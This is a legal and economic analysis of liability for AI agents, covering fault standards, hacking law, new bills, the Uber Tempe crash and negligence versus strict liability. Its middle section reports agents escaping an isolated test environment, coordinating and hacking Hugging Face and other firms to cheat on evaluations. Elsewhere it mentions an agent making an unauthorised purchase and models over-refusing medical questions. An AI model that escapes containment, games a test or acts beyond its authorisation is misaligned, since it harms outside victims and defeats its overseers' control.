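| Intent | The defendant wanted the harm | The manager switched off approval so that a tenant would freeze |
| Knowledge | The defendant was practically certain that harm would follow | The manager saw the agent close this report, knew the tenant would almost certainly die, and left it closed |
| Recklessness | The defendant consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustified risk | The manager had read tests showing that the agent often closed genuine heating reports, and wanted to save on overtime |
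| Criminal negligence | The defendant failed to notice a substantial risk, in gross departure from reasonable care | The manager never asked whether anyone had tested the agent, despite the elderly tenants and the January weather |
| Strict liability offence | The defendant broke the rule | A statute required approval, so the manager's state of mind would not matter |

In many states a reckless killing is manslaughter, and killing someone through criminal negligence is a less serious homicide offense. Criminal negligence is enough for a conviction mainly when someone dies or suffers a serious injury. If an agent deleted a client's database, prosecutors would usually have to prove at least recklessness.

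Recklessness, unlike criminal negligence, requires that the defendant was aware of the risk. A written risk assessment can prove awareness, but a company is usually still better off writing one. Taking a risk is reckless only if the risk was unjustified, and a good assessment records why a further precaution was not worth its cost. US courts can also treat wilful blindness as knowledge if the defendant believed that a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it.

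### The Hugging Face breach and similar incidents

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had escaped a test environment meant to be isolated and attacked Hugging Face. METR later found that more than 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them had carried out the attack, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and broke in to cheat on it, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

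Hugging Face said the agents had gained access to some internal datasets and several service credentials. Virtualization Review (2026) reports that the company found no evidence that the agents had altered its public models, datasets or software supply chain. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the agents also compromised a client of Modal, another technology firm.

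In other incidents in May, OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki site and the coding platform RubyGems to share test answers. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its model Claude hacked outside systems during security exercises, and Google confirmed that its model Gemini had hacked other companies.

Nobody at these companies told the agents to attack anyone, which seems to rule out intent. Recklessness is more plausible, at least for OpenAI, which said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the evaluation. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a test of how well a model can hack measures very little if the model refuses to try. With those safeguards off, the isolated environment became the main protection for everyone outside it, so it matters most whether staff knew that the isolation might fail. If they had learned about the May incidents by July, prosecutors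 could use that to show that they knew.

Anthropic's cases look different. In its September assessment, Anthropic traced them to a misconfiguration that had left the test systems connected to the internet. Someone who doesn't realise a system is online isn't consciously disregarding the risk, so this would be criminal negligence at most, and only if the mistake was gross.

### Why prosecutors would struggle to use the hacking statute

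Even clear proof of recklessness might not be enough for a hacking charge. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it an offence to recklessly cause damage, but only for someone who intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation. The statute doesn't clearly cover someone who recklessly let an agent break in.

Justice Department guidance requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the department, says in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) that he would not consider a charge under the present statute. A criminal who sends an agent to steal data is easier to prosecute, because the criminal has the intent and the agent is only a tool.

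Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing on 30 September that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on OpenAI's incidents, they would "read like a criminal indictment". The substitution shows how serious the conduct was, but it also adds what prosecutors lack, a person who meant to break in. If an employee had broken in on the company's behalf, prosecutors could probably have charged the company too, since US federal law generally attributes employees' crimes to their employer when they act within their jobs and at least partly for its benefit.

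Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, is more pessimistic. In a Bloomberg interview quoted in The Next Web's *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear, Bloomberg says* (2026), he warned that current law might hold nobody responsible if an agent did something that would be a crime if a person did it. He may well be right about hacking law, but his warning is less convincing for civil negligence claims. Roll Call reports that Ohm thought state tort law and the FTC's powers over unfair practices could both be used to hold AI companies accountable.

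Some lawyers think the hacking statute could apply. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) points out that no court has ruled on the question and cites two cases in support. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-replicating program spread across university and military computers and caused damage without further direction from him. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a court let customers proceed with a claim that a remote software update had damaged their cars.

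Both cases help prosecutors when the defendant did not intend the damage, but they help little when the defendant did not intend the access. Morris released a program he had designed to enter other people's computers, and Porsche meant to send its update to the cars. But OpenAI's staff apparently meant the agents to stay inside the test environment. A court would have to extend *Morris* considerably to convict them.

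Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that repeated incidents change the legal position. The first company whose agents did this could say it had no idea they would, but after several incidents no company could. That makes recklessness much easier to prove. Knowledge is harder to prove. Suppose one test run in 10,000 ends in a break-in and a company carries out a million runs. The company can be practically certain that some runs will end in break-ins, with an average of about 100, even though any given run is very unlikely to. Criminal law has generally been reluctant to count this kind of statistical certainty as knowledge. For example, a firm that builds skyscrapers for decades can be almost sure that a worker will eventually die, but prosecutors don't charge it with murder.

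### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to close the gap by amending the hacking statute. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would make both operators and developers liable for hacking by agents, in criminal and civil cases. (Senator Mark Warner's similarly named AI AGENT Act is a different bill.)

Descriptions of the fault standards conflict. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report, gives the most detail:

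| | Operator | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Described by 葉 | Knows that its agent will "recklessly" cause damage or loss by hacking | Failed to use reasonable safeguards against hacking, and knew or should have known that the agent could hack |
| Described by Hawley before the announcement, according to Roll Call | Reckless deployment | Reckless design |

The wording for operators affects who could be convicted. If prosecutors had to prove that an operator knew its agent would cause this damage, hardly any operator would be guilty, since people rarely know this in advance. If recklessness were enough, the offence would cover a company that ignored repeated warnings that its agent was probing other firms' systems. The second reading fits Hawley's description better and is probably what the sponsors intend, but a court would apply the text of the statute.

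The standard for convicting developers is lower in 葉's account. "Should have known" and "reasonable safeguards" are the language of ordinary negligence, and the description doesn't require a gross departure from reasonable care. Criminal liability on that basis would be unusual, particularly if prison is possible. Reckless design would be a much more conventional test. Treating developers more strictly makes some sense, because they can test for hacking ability before release and most operators can't. A company that builds and runs its own agents, as OpenAI did in July, could face both standards.

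Targeted News Service's *Murphy, Hawley Announce Breakthrough Bipartisan Legislation* (2026) carries a press release headlined with a warning to AI developers to prioritise safety "or Face Prison Time". Murphy said executives could be among those imprisoned. First offences under the present statute mostly carry maximum sentences of one to ten years, depending on the offence, and an amendment might simply extend these. The bill would also let state attorneys general bring cases alongside the federal government.

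The senators announced the bill on 1 October 2026. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that day that they had introduced it, while *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) described only plans to introduce it. The bill has no legal force unless Congress passes it, and the White House has preferred civil lawsuits to new rules. Even if it passes, the Constitution's ban on retroactive criminal laws would prevent prosecutors from using it for the attack on Hugging Face.

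### The safety driver in Tempe

Nobody has yet gone to prison for failing to supervise an AI agent, but prosecutors have won a conviction against Rafaela Vasquez for failing to supervise a self-driving car. She was the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road when the car hit her at about 39 miles an hour.

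The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her correctly. Vasquez looked away from the road for about a third of the drive and looked up about a second before the crash. Her lawyers said she was only listening to the television show on her phone and had been checking work messages on another device.

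A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Endangerment in Arizona requires recklessness, a higher level of fault than the negligence in the original charge, but it is the lesser offence because it punishes creating a danger, whether or not anyone dies.

Uber had made some of the decisions that led to the crash. Some months earlier, it had stopped putting a second employee in each test car, and it had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and doing too little to supervise its drivers.

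Sheila Polk, the county attorney who reviewed the case, nevertheless announced in March 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She didn't explain her reasons in detail. Arizona law was probably one obstacle, because it mostly ties a company's guilt for serious crimes to its directors and senior managers. Different teams had decided on staffing, braking and training, so prosecutors might not have found one senior person who was aware of the whole risk. By contrast, Vasquez was alone in the car, and a camera had filmed her.

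This is the "crumple zone" problem that Elish described, except that here the operator also ends up with a criminal record. Still, Vasquez bears some blame. People are bad at watching reliable machines, but having a show on during a shift is much worse than letting one's attention drift.

### Moving responsibility away from the driver's seat

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge" while a government-authorised self-driving feature is on, and cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives. That person is still responsible for things like insurance and seat belts, and must take over after a reasonable transition period if the car signals a handover.

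A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", is legally responsible for the driving. A regulator can fine it, order changes or suspend its authorisation. The Act mostly deals with driving mistakes through these powers, and its harshest criminal penalties are for dishonesty. A company that gives regulators false safety information, or withholds it, commits an offence, and certain managers can be guilty too. If a death or serious injury results, the maximum sentence is 14 years in prison. The government has planned to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

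The Act probably would not have protected Vasquez. To qualify for authorisation, a car must be able to drive safely without a person monitoring it and ready to step in immediately, and Uber's test car depended on such a person. So British law moves responsibility away from the person only once the car no longer needs watching.

Nothing similar exists for AI agents, but the idea would apply to them fairly well. An employee who has to approve an agent's payments would stay responsible for approving them carelessly. If a supplier sold the agent as safe to leave alone, the supplier would be responsible for what the agent did unattended. Deciding which agents qualify would be difficult. A regulator can test a car because it does one job on public roads, but a general-purpose agent may do a different job for every customer.

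### When managers and companies are guilty

US courts sometimes convict senior managers who neither took part in an offence nor knew about it. John Park ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 874 shops and about 36,000 employees. Food inspectors warned him after finding rats in one of its warehouses, and a later inspection found more. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction, which carried a $250 fine, because he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and had not done so.

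Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, a manager can avoid conviction by showing that he or she was powerless to prevent the violation, but delegating the work isn't enough. After a salmonella outbreak in 2010, two executives of an egg company pleaded guilty under the doctrine and were each sentenced to three months in jail. An appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016.

The doctrine depends on particular statutes, mostly covering food, drugs and pollution, and no equivalent statute covers AI agents in general. If Congress wrote one, whoever had the power to fund or order better supervision could be prosecuted. In the Uber case, that would have meant someone senior to the driver. But convicting people without personal fault seems hard to justify when even careful managers can't prevent every mistake an agent makes, so the statute would need to specify which precautions they must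 take.

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 puts the main burden on the employer, which must protect its workers and other people affected by its business from risks to their health and safety "so far as is reasonably practicable". Once prosecutors show that there was a risk, the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. An employer can be prosecuted even if nobody has been hurt.

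The standard is also stricter than the Hand formula. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), which concerned a miner killed by a collapsing roadway, the Court of Appeal held that an employer could leave out a precaution only if its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk. Suppose an on-call reviewer for heating reports would cost a British property manager £9,000 a year and prevent £6,000 of expected harm. The Hand formula would not require the reviewer, but the British duty probably would, because the cost is only one and a half times the benefit.

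A company that breaches this duty faces an unlimited fine. Directors and managers who consented to the breach, or whose neglect led to it, are also guilty and can go to prison for up to two years. If someone dies, the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 lets a court convict a company for a gross failure in how its senior managers organised its work, without finding any individual manager guilty. That would have helped prosecutors in a case like Uber's. Neither Act would help much with the Hugging Face incident, because both protect people's health and lives, and the agents took data.

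### Whether criminal penalties would improve supervision

The best argument for criminal penalties is that civil claims often don't deter careless companies. *Media Monitor* reports that Hugging Face chose not to sue OpenAI. Other victims may lose too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile, or the economic loss rule may bar their claims. A start-up with $300,000 in the bank has little financial reason to care whether an accident costs $1 million or $50 million, since either would bankrupt it. Its founders would still want to avoid prison. Prosecutors can also bring a case when no victim is willing to pay for a lawsuit.

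Prosecutors tend to charge the person whose fault is easiest to prove. With an AI agent, that may well be the employee who clicked "approve", since a good log records the name and the time. It may be harder to prove who decided to give that employee 400 requests a day, because that decision may have been made over months of meetings. Any new offence should therefore require proof that the defendant had real authority over the agent's permissions or staffing. Otherwise, companies could satisfy the law by appointing a junior employee to take responsibility.

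The other worry is that fear of prosecution would make people hide incidents. An engineer who notices that an agent has entered another firm's system might hesitate to put it in writing. But companies already keep incidents quiet without that threat. OpenAI did not disclose the incidents in May until outside researchers uncovered them, and the law probably did not require it to. Transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois cover only "critical safety incidents", such as those causing more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

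Aviation offers some evidence that legal protection can make people report more. In 2001 a Danish law guaranteed that air traffic controllers would not be punished for their own mistakes if they reported them. Reports rose from about 15 in the year before to 980 in the year after, according to a 2003 account by Peter Nørbjerg of the Danish air traffic control service. The law also made reporting compulsory and punished people who failed to report, so immunity alone may not explain the increase.

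A similar rule for AI agents could protect anyone who promptly reported an honest mistake and make it a crime to conceal a serious incident. The protection should not cover recklessness, because a company could then disregard a known danger and escape punishment by reporting the result. If Congress created new hacking offences without a duty to report, prosecutors would often have to wait for outsiders to discover the attacks, as they did in May.

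## Choosing between negligence and strict liability

An operator that supervised its agent reasonably is not liable in negligence for harm the agent still causes, but it would have to pay under strict liability. Which rule makes operators more careful depends largely on whether they can afford the damages and how well courts can judge their care.

### What a solvent operator would spend

In 1980 the economist Steven Shavell worked out how each rule affects a defendant that wants to keep its own costs down. The hosting firm whose agent might delete $5 million of client data illustrates his model. It can choose from the same three precautions: deletion caps, human approval and round-the-clock watching. The table assumes that the firm can pay any damages and that courts apply the Hand formula correctly, so caps and approval count as reasonable care.

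| Precautions | Their yearly cost | Expected harm | Firm's total cost under negligence | Firm's total cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Caps | $10,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Caps and approval | $35,000 | $10,000 | $35,000 | $45,000 |
| All three | $155,000 | $4,000 | $155,000 | $159,000 |

Under either rule, the firm does best to pay for both caps and approval. Adding approval ends its liability under negligence, and under strict liability the extra $25,000 it spends on approval is less than the $30,000 in damages it expects to avoid. Strict liability therefore doesn't increase this firm's supervision, but it shifts the remaining $10,000 of harm from the clients to the firm.

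Some harm seems unavoidable for now, even with precautions. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes an OpenAI agent that spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission, even though the company had built in safeguards against unauthorised purchases.

### Whether to run the agent at all

The residual harm matters when the firm decides whether to use the agent. Suppose the agent earns $40,000 a year before these costs. Under negligence, the firm makes $5,000 after paying for the precautions, so it runs the agent. Under strict liability, it also expects to pay $10,000 in damages, which turns the profit into a $5,000 loss, so it does not run the agent. Strict liability gives the efficient result here because the agent produces $40,000 of value but costs the firm and its clients a combined $45,000.

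Economists call this a difference in activity level, meaning how much of a risky activity someone does rather than how carefully they do it. The number of agents a firm runs is also part of its activity level. A firm that runs twice as many agents, all carefully supervised, causes roughly twice as much of the harm that careful supervision doesn't prevent, but under negligence it pays for none of that harm.

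Shavell showed that the result changes if the victims are customers who understand the risk. Clients who knew about the $10,000 would want to pay $10,000 less for hosting, so the firm would drop the agent even under negligence. The choice of rule therefore matters most when the victims are strangers or customers who do not know that an agent is handling their data.

A court could in principle reach the same result under negligence law by treating "don't use the agent" as a precaution. Giving up the agent would cost the firm $5,000 of profit and prevent $10,000 of harm, so the Hand formula would require it. But judges rarely ask whether an activity is worth its risks. Ramakrishnan discusses a lorry driver who takes a longer route because it is prettier, which puts more pedestrians at risk. Few judges, if any, would let a jury find the driver negligent for choosing that route.

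Gabriel Weil, who favours strict liability for advanced AI, considers this a fundamental gap. He argues that if nobody knows how to prevent a model's dangerous behaviour, a court cannot identify a missing precaution. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model can itself be careless. He cites the English case of *Bolton v Stone* (1951), in which Lord Reid, one of the judges, said that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. He also cites a 2014 Pennsylvania decision that a company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use.

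Ramakrishnan is probably right about an agent that is obviously too dangerous to use. But the hosting firm's agent does only slightly more harm than good, which a court could discover only by examining the firm's profits. Negligence law is likely to miss agents like this, and the harm could add up if thousands of companies run them.

### Operators that could not pay the damages

Now suppose the hosting firm has only $4 million. It is partly judgment-proof, meaning it is too poor or underinsured to pay all the damages a court could award. A deletion would bankrupt it, but because it cannot lose more than it has, it plans for a loss of $4 million instead of $5 million.

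| Precautions | Firm's total cost under negligence | Firm's total cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| None | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Caps | $42,000 | $42,000 |
| Caps and approval | $35,000 | $43,000 |

Under strict liability the firm now stops at the caps, because approval costs $25,000 and saves only $24,000 in expected damages. Under negligence it still buys approval, which ends its liability and saves $32,000. (This matters only if the agent earns more than $42,000, since otherwise strict liability would stop the firm from running it at all.)

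In this example, negligence has an advantage only if the firm has between about $3.1 million and $4.2 million. Outside that range, the firm does the same thing under both rules. A richer firm buys approval, while a poorer one stops at caps, or buys nothing if it has less than about $830,000.

The result also depends on how courts treat causation. A reviewer would have stopped three-quarters of the deletions that get past the caps, so a court applying the more-likely-than-not standard would probably make a firm that skipped approval pay for all of them. If the deletions a reviewer would have stopped could be identified from logs, the firm would pay only for those. Its cost with caps alone would then fall to $34,000, so it would skip approval under negligence too.

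Ramakrishnan applies the argument to a developer worth $5 billion that could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 1%. An advanced one costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1%. He thinks negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to choose one of the better programmes.

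Negligence can induce the developer to adopt the advanced programme. With the basic programme, the developer would expect to lose 1% of $5 billion, or $50 million, for a total cost of $60 million. If courts required the advanced programme, it would comply and save $10 million compared with the basic one. But society should want the comprehensive programme, because it prevents far more harm than it costs. The developer would never rationally pay $200 million for it, since it expects to lose only $100 million if it takes no precautions. Negligence therefore reduces the judgment-proof problem but cannot solve it for the largest risks.

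Weil has suggested awarding punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal the danger of one too large for the developer to pay for, so that it pays while it still can. Ramakrishnan makes a more practical point in favor of negligence. A company's lawyer can tell its managers that following best practice may save the company from bankruptcy, but could not make that argument under strict liability.

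### When courts misjudge care or cannot see it

The figures so far depend on courts knowing what reasonable care is. If hindsight led juries to demand round-the-clock watching, the solvent firm would not pay for it. It would keep its caps and approval and accept $10,000 in expected damages, because its total cost would be $45,000, far less than the $155,000 cost of complying. A standard that is much too high therefore turns negligence into strict liability. If courts required only caps, the firm would adopt nothing more and leave its clients with $40,000 of expected harm.

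Uncertainty about the standard can also lead a firm to spend too much. Suppose the firm has bought caps and approval but thinks there is a 50% chance that a jury would still find it negligent, so it expects to pay $5,000 a year in damages. A further check costs $3,000 and prevents only $2,000 of harm. But if the check also cut the chance of losing in court to 10%, expected damages would fall to $800, and the firm would buy it.

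Strict liability avoids these mistakes because the court does not have to judge the firm's care, but the court still has to set damages correctly. If awards covered only half of what clients lost, the firm would stop at caps under either rule.

Courts also can't verify some precautions. Suppose an engineer could spend $3,000 of time a year studying the agent's near misses, which would halve the remaining chance of a deletion and prevent $5,000 of expected harm. If nobody could later prove how well the engineer had done this, a firm that already had caps and approval would gain nothing from it under negligence. Under strict liability, the firm would save a net $2,000.

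Much of supervision is hard to observe, including how attentively a reviewer reads and how carefully someone words the agent's instructions. This is probably the best economic argument for making operators strictly liable. The argument weakens as logs and planted test requests make more of the supervision visible.

### Benefits that the operator does not keep

An agent can also help people who never pay for it. Suppose the hosting firm's agent fixes security holes that criminals would otherwise use to attack strangers, who gain $15,000 a year as a result. The agent now does $10,000 more good than harm. Under strict liability the firm would still lose $5,000 and shut the agent down, while under negligence it would keep the agent running.

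One of Ramakrishnan's main objections to strict liability for developers is that it would lead them to restrict what their general-purpose models do, because they cannot charge for many of the benefits these models bring. For example, a model might refuse too many questions about the safe dose of a common medicine if its developer had to pay whenever someone misused the answer. Ramakrishnan thinks liability has probably already driven useful products such as vaccines off the market.

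Shavell and Weil would keep strict liability and subsidize the outside benefits. Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could do this precisely enough. A general grant would not change a developer's reasons for refusing the question about medicine, so the subsidy would have to specifically reward answering that kind of question.

The objection is less convincing for operators, since a business can usually charge for most of the good its agent does. Negligence is also a crude way to reward outside benefits, because it spares the hosting firm $10,000 regardless of their size. If the benefits were worth only $2,000, the agent would do more harm than good and the firm would still run it.

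### Whether liability discourages companies from studying their risks

If a company's tests show that an agent sometimes deletes the wrong data, the company can use the report to help prevent a deletion. A claimant can also use it to help prove that the company knew about the danger, which may lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan warns that liability therefore gives companies a reason not to investigate or disclose risks. He thinks the problem may be worse for AI than for products such as cars and chemicals, where regulators press manufacturers to test and report.

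Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability would not remove the problem. Claimants would no longer have to prove carelessness, but evidence of fault would still increase punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering. Strict liability could even make matters worse. A developer can offer a model through its own servers, which can log how people use it, or publish the model for anyone to run. After a cyberattack, victims would find it harder to prove that the attacker had used the published model. Both rules therefore reward the developer for publishing the model, but under negligence a jury might find that choice careless.

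The choice of liability rule also affects an operator's incentive to keep logs. Under negligence, a good log can prove that the operator took care. That proof helps the operator much less under strict liability, and the log may be the only evidence that its agent caused the harm. Logs would still help an operator recover money from a supplier, but a law that made operators strictly liable should probably also require them to keep logs, or presume that their agents caused the harm if they have none.

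Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is not enough. He wants government institutions or neutral experts to check that developers are investigating and reducing their risks.

### The case for strict liability, and Singapore's doubts

Supporters of strict liability argue that negligence is too hard for victims to prove. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a model bill in July. Its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that proving negligence is impossible when the design, training and safety decisions are hidden inside a few companies. Weil argues that causation is also hard to prove, because a victim who shows that a developer skipped a safety test must still show that the test would have prevented the injury. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax this requirement when carelessness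 is clear, as in *Zuchowicz*.

The institute compares frontier AI with blasting and storing explosives, which US courts treat as abnormally dangerous activities subject to strict liability. That doctrine fits developers awkwardly because, as Ramakrishnan points out, courts have generally applied it to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. This would suggest applying it to operators instead, but the doctrine also excludes activities in common use, and companies are quickly making agents common.

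The bill avoids both difficulties by writing the rule into a statute. It covers only general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and only catastrophic harm: at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A $5 million deletion falls far below the property damage threshold. The computing threshold could also miss dangerous models as developers learn to train them with less computation.

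IMDA's group in Singapore was divided over strict liability. Some members liked that victims would receive compensation without having to trace a fault through training, system design and operation. Others worried about moral hazard. End users might take less care if someone else bore the loss, and companies that had invested in testing and guardrails would face the same liability as those that had not.

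The worry about end users is reasonable. If the hosting firm pays for every deletion, its clients have less reason to keep their own backups, unless courts reduce damages for clients who don't. The worry about companies is weaker because, although careful and careless firms would owe the same amount after an accident, a careful firm would have fewer accidents. The hosting firm expects to pay $10,000 a year with caps and approval, and $100,000 with no precautions. Some members of the group added that companies knew agents were unpredictable when they chose to use them, so having acted responsibly should not by itself excuse the companies.

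The group also discussed narrower versions of strict liability, such as limiting it to high-risk uses, to sales to consumers, or to people one or two steps removed from the agent. Another option was to cap damages, which would make the risk easier for companies to bear. But a $4 million cap would have the same effect on the hosting firm as having only $4 million, and under strict liability the firm would stop paying for human approval.

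### Who would pay under the current proposals

According to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI czar David Sacks support making developers pay and argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Most current proposals for new rules also target developers.

| Proposal or law | Who pays | For what | Position of the operator |
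|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIM Act, a US House draft | Developers | Harm caused by their agents | Not the target |
| AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill | Mainly developers | Harm from defective AI systems | Liable after a substantial modification or intentional misuse, or if the developer cannot answer for the harm |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Frontier developers | Catastrophic harm | Exempt |
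| Trump America AI Act, a US Senate draft | Developers and operators | Foreseeable harm | Owes its own duty of care |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, and sometimes importers and sellers | Injury and some damage to property or data | Liable if it substantially modified the product |

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October 2026. Targeted News Service gives its full name as the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act. Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes it as helping people harmed by AI to claim damages from developers. Third parties need this help most because they have no contract to rely on.

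Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley's AI LEAD Act would extend product liability to AI. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, lists claims against developers for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and selling an unreasonably dangerous product. Some of these claims are less strict than they sound. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that a plaintiff could prove a design defect by showing that a reasonable alternative design was available. This test is close to asking whether the developer took reasonable care.

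The bill treats an operator as a developer if it substantially modifies a system or intentionally misuses it contrary to its intended use. Poor supervision alone would not normally meet either test. If the operator has met neither test, and the developer is in court and solvent, the judge must dismiss the operator from the case. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) also notes that operators can be dismissed this way. According to the summary, the bill leaves state law in force except where the two conflict, so it is unclear whether a claimant could still pursue an ordinary negligence claim against the operator.

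If the developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the operator can be liable instead, even if its supervision was excellent. The operator would therefore have good reason to choose a solvent developer, but little extra reason to supervise.

The Trump America AI Act is an exception. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), this discussion draft would require both developers and operators to take care to prevent foreseeable harm. The Hawley–Murphy bill on hacking by agents also covers both groups.

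### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU has gone further than the US. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. IMDA notes that product liability in Singapore does not cover losses from AI.

A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Two sets of rules make this easier to prove:

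- **Disclosure:** once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to hand over relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- **Presumptions:** the court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

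The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence of its own.

If the tenant who was hospitalised with hypothermia lived in the EU and the repairs agent was new in 2027, she could use the directive against the company that built it without having to explain how the model confused two messages. But she would have to rely on national negligence law for a claim against the management company, unless that company had substantially modified the agent.

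The directive would not help the hosting firm's business clients. Only individuals can claim under it, and it covers neither purely financial losses nor data used for professional purposes.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based claims, including some against operators. The EU has made it easier to sue the companies that make agents, but has done much less to ease claims against the companies that supervise them.

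### How developer liability affects the operator's supervision

Making developers liable need not weaken supervision if operators still face negligence claims. But a claimant who can collect from a wealthy developer without proving carelessness has little reason to investigate the operator as well. If the claimant sues only the developer, a careless operator pays nothing unless the developer can recover the money from it.

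Suppose the hosting firm expects to pay only part of the damages when its supervision is poor. With caps alone, expected harm is $40,000, so the firm would stop paying $25,000 for approval if its share of the damages fell below 62.5%. Below about 17%, it would drop the caps too. Expected harm would then return to $100,000 a year, although $35,000 of precautions could prevent most of it.

The developer could not easily make up for weak supervision by the firm. It can train a more reliable model, but it does not know which of the firm's data is irreplaceable and cannot choose who reviews deletions. It can sell the agent with caps switched on by default, which would help with operators that never change their settings. It could also require supervision in its contracts, or charge more to customers that supervise badly.

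Some proposals would restrict those contracts. The Future of Life Institute's bill would void terms that make others cover a frontier developer's liability. This would protect small companies from taking on risks they cannot control, but it should not stop a developer from recovering losses caused by an operator's carelessness.

Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several US senators want both the makers and the users of advanced models to be liable, which they argue would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents. A no-fault compensation fund, another option Haykel considers, would pay victims quickly without making anyone liable. Operators would then have less reason to supervise their agents, unless operators with more accidents had to pay more into the fund.

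The most promising arrangement for supervision may be one that IMDA's group discussed, in which one company compensates the victim and then recovers money from the others according to how much each controlled. If a developer paid for a deletion and then showed that the hosting firm had no caps, the hosting firm could end up with most of the bill. The group had not worked out who should pay first, and the companies might argue for years over technical evidence. But the victim would not have to wait for them to settle the dispute, and the hosting firm would still have a reason to buy the caps.

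## Designing a safe harbor for operators who take listed precautions

Under negligence law, the hosting firm has to guess whether a jury would expect it to spend $25,000 a year on human approval of deletions. A safe harbor fully or partly protects defendants who took listed precautions, so the firm could check the list in advance. Whether a safe harbor also improves supervision depends on what the list contains and how much protection the operator gets.

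### What the operator gets, and who has to prove what

Full immunity ends the claim once the operator shows that it took the listed precautions, even if it was careless in some other way. A judge can often dismiss the case before the claimant has seen any of the operator's records. An affirmative defence produces the same result later in the case. The claimant must prove duty, breach, causation and damage as usual, but the operator still wins if it proves that it followed the list.

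A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care is weaker. Once the operator proves that it followed the list, the court assumes it was careful unless the claimant shows otherwise. But a negligence claimant has to prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption may change very little unless the statute requires unusually strong evidence to overcome it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on certifying AI systems, describes a weak presumption, which a claimant could overcome with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it.

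A cap on damages still lets an injured person sue and win, but limits how much the operator pays. Connecticut's 2021 cybersecurity law is a mild version because it bars only punitive damages against companies that follow a recognised security framework.

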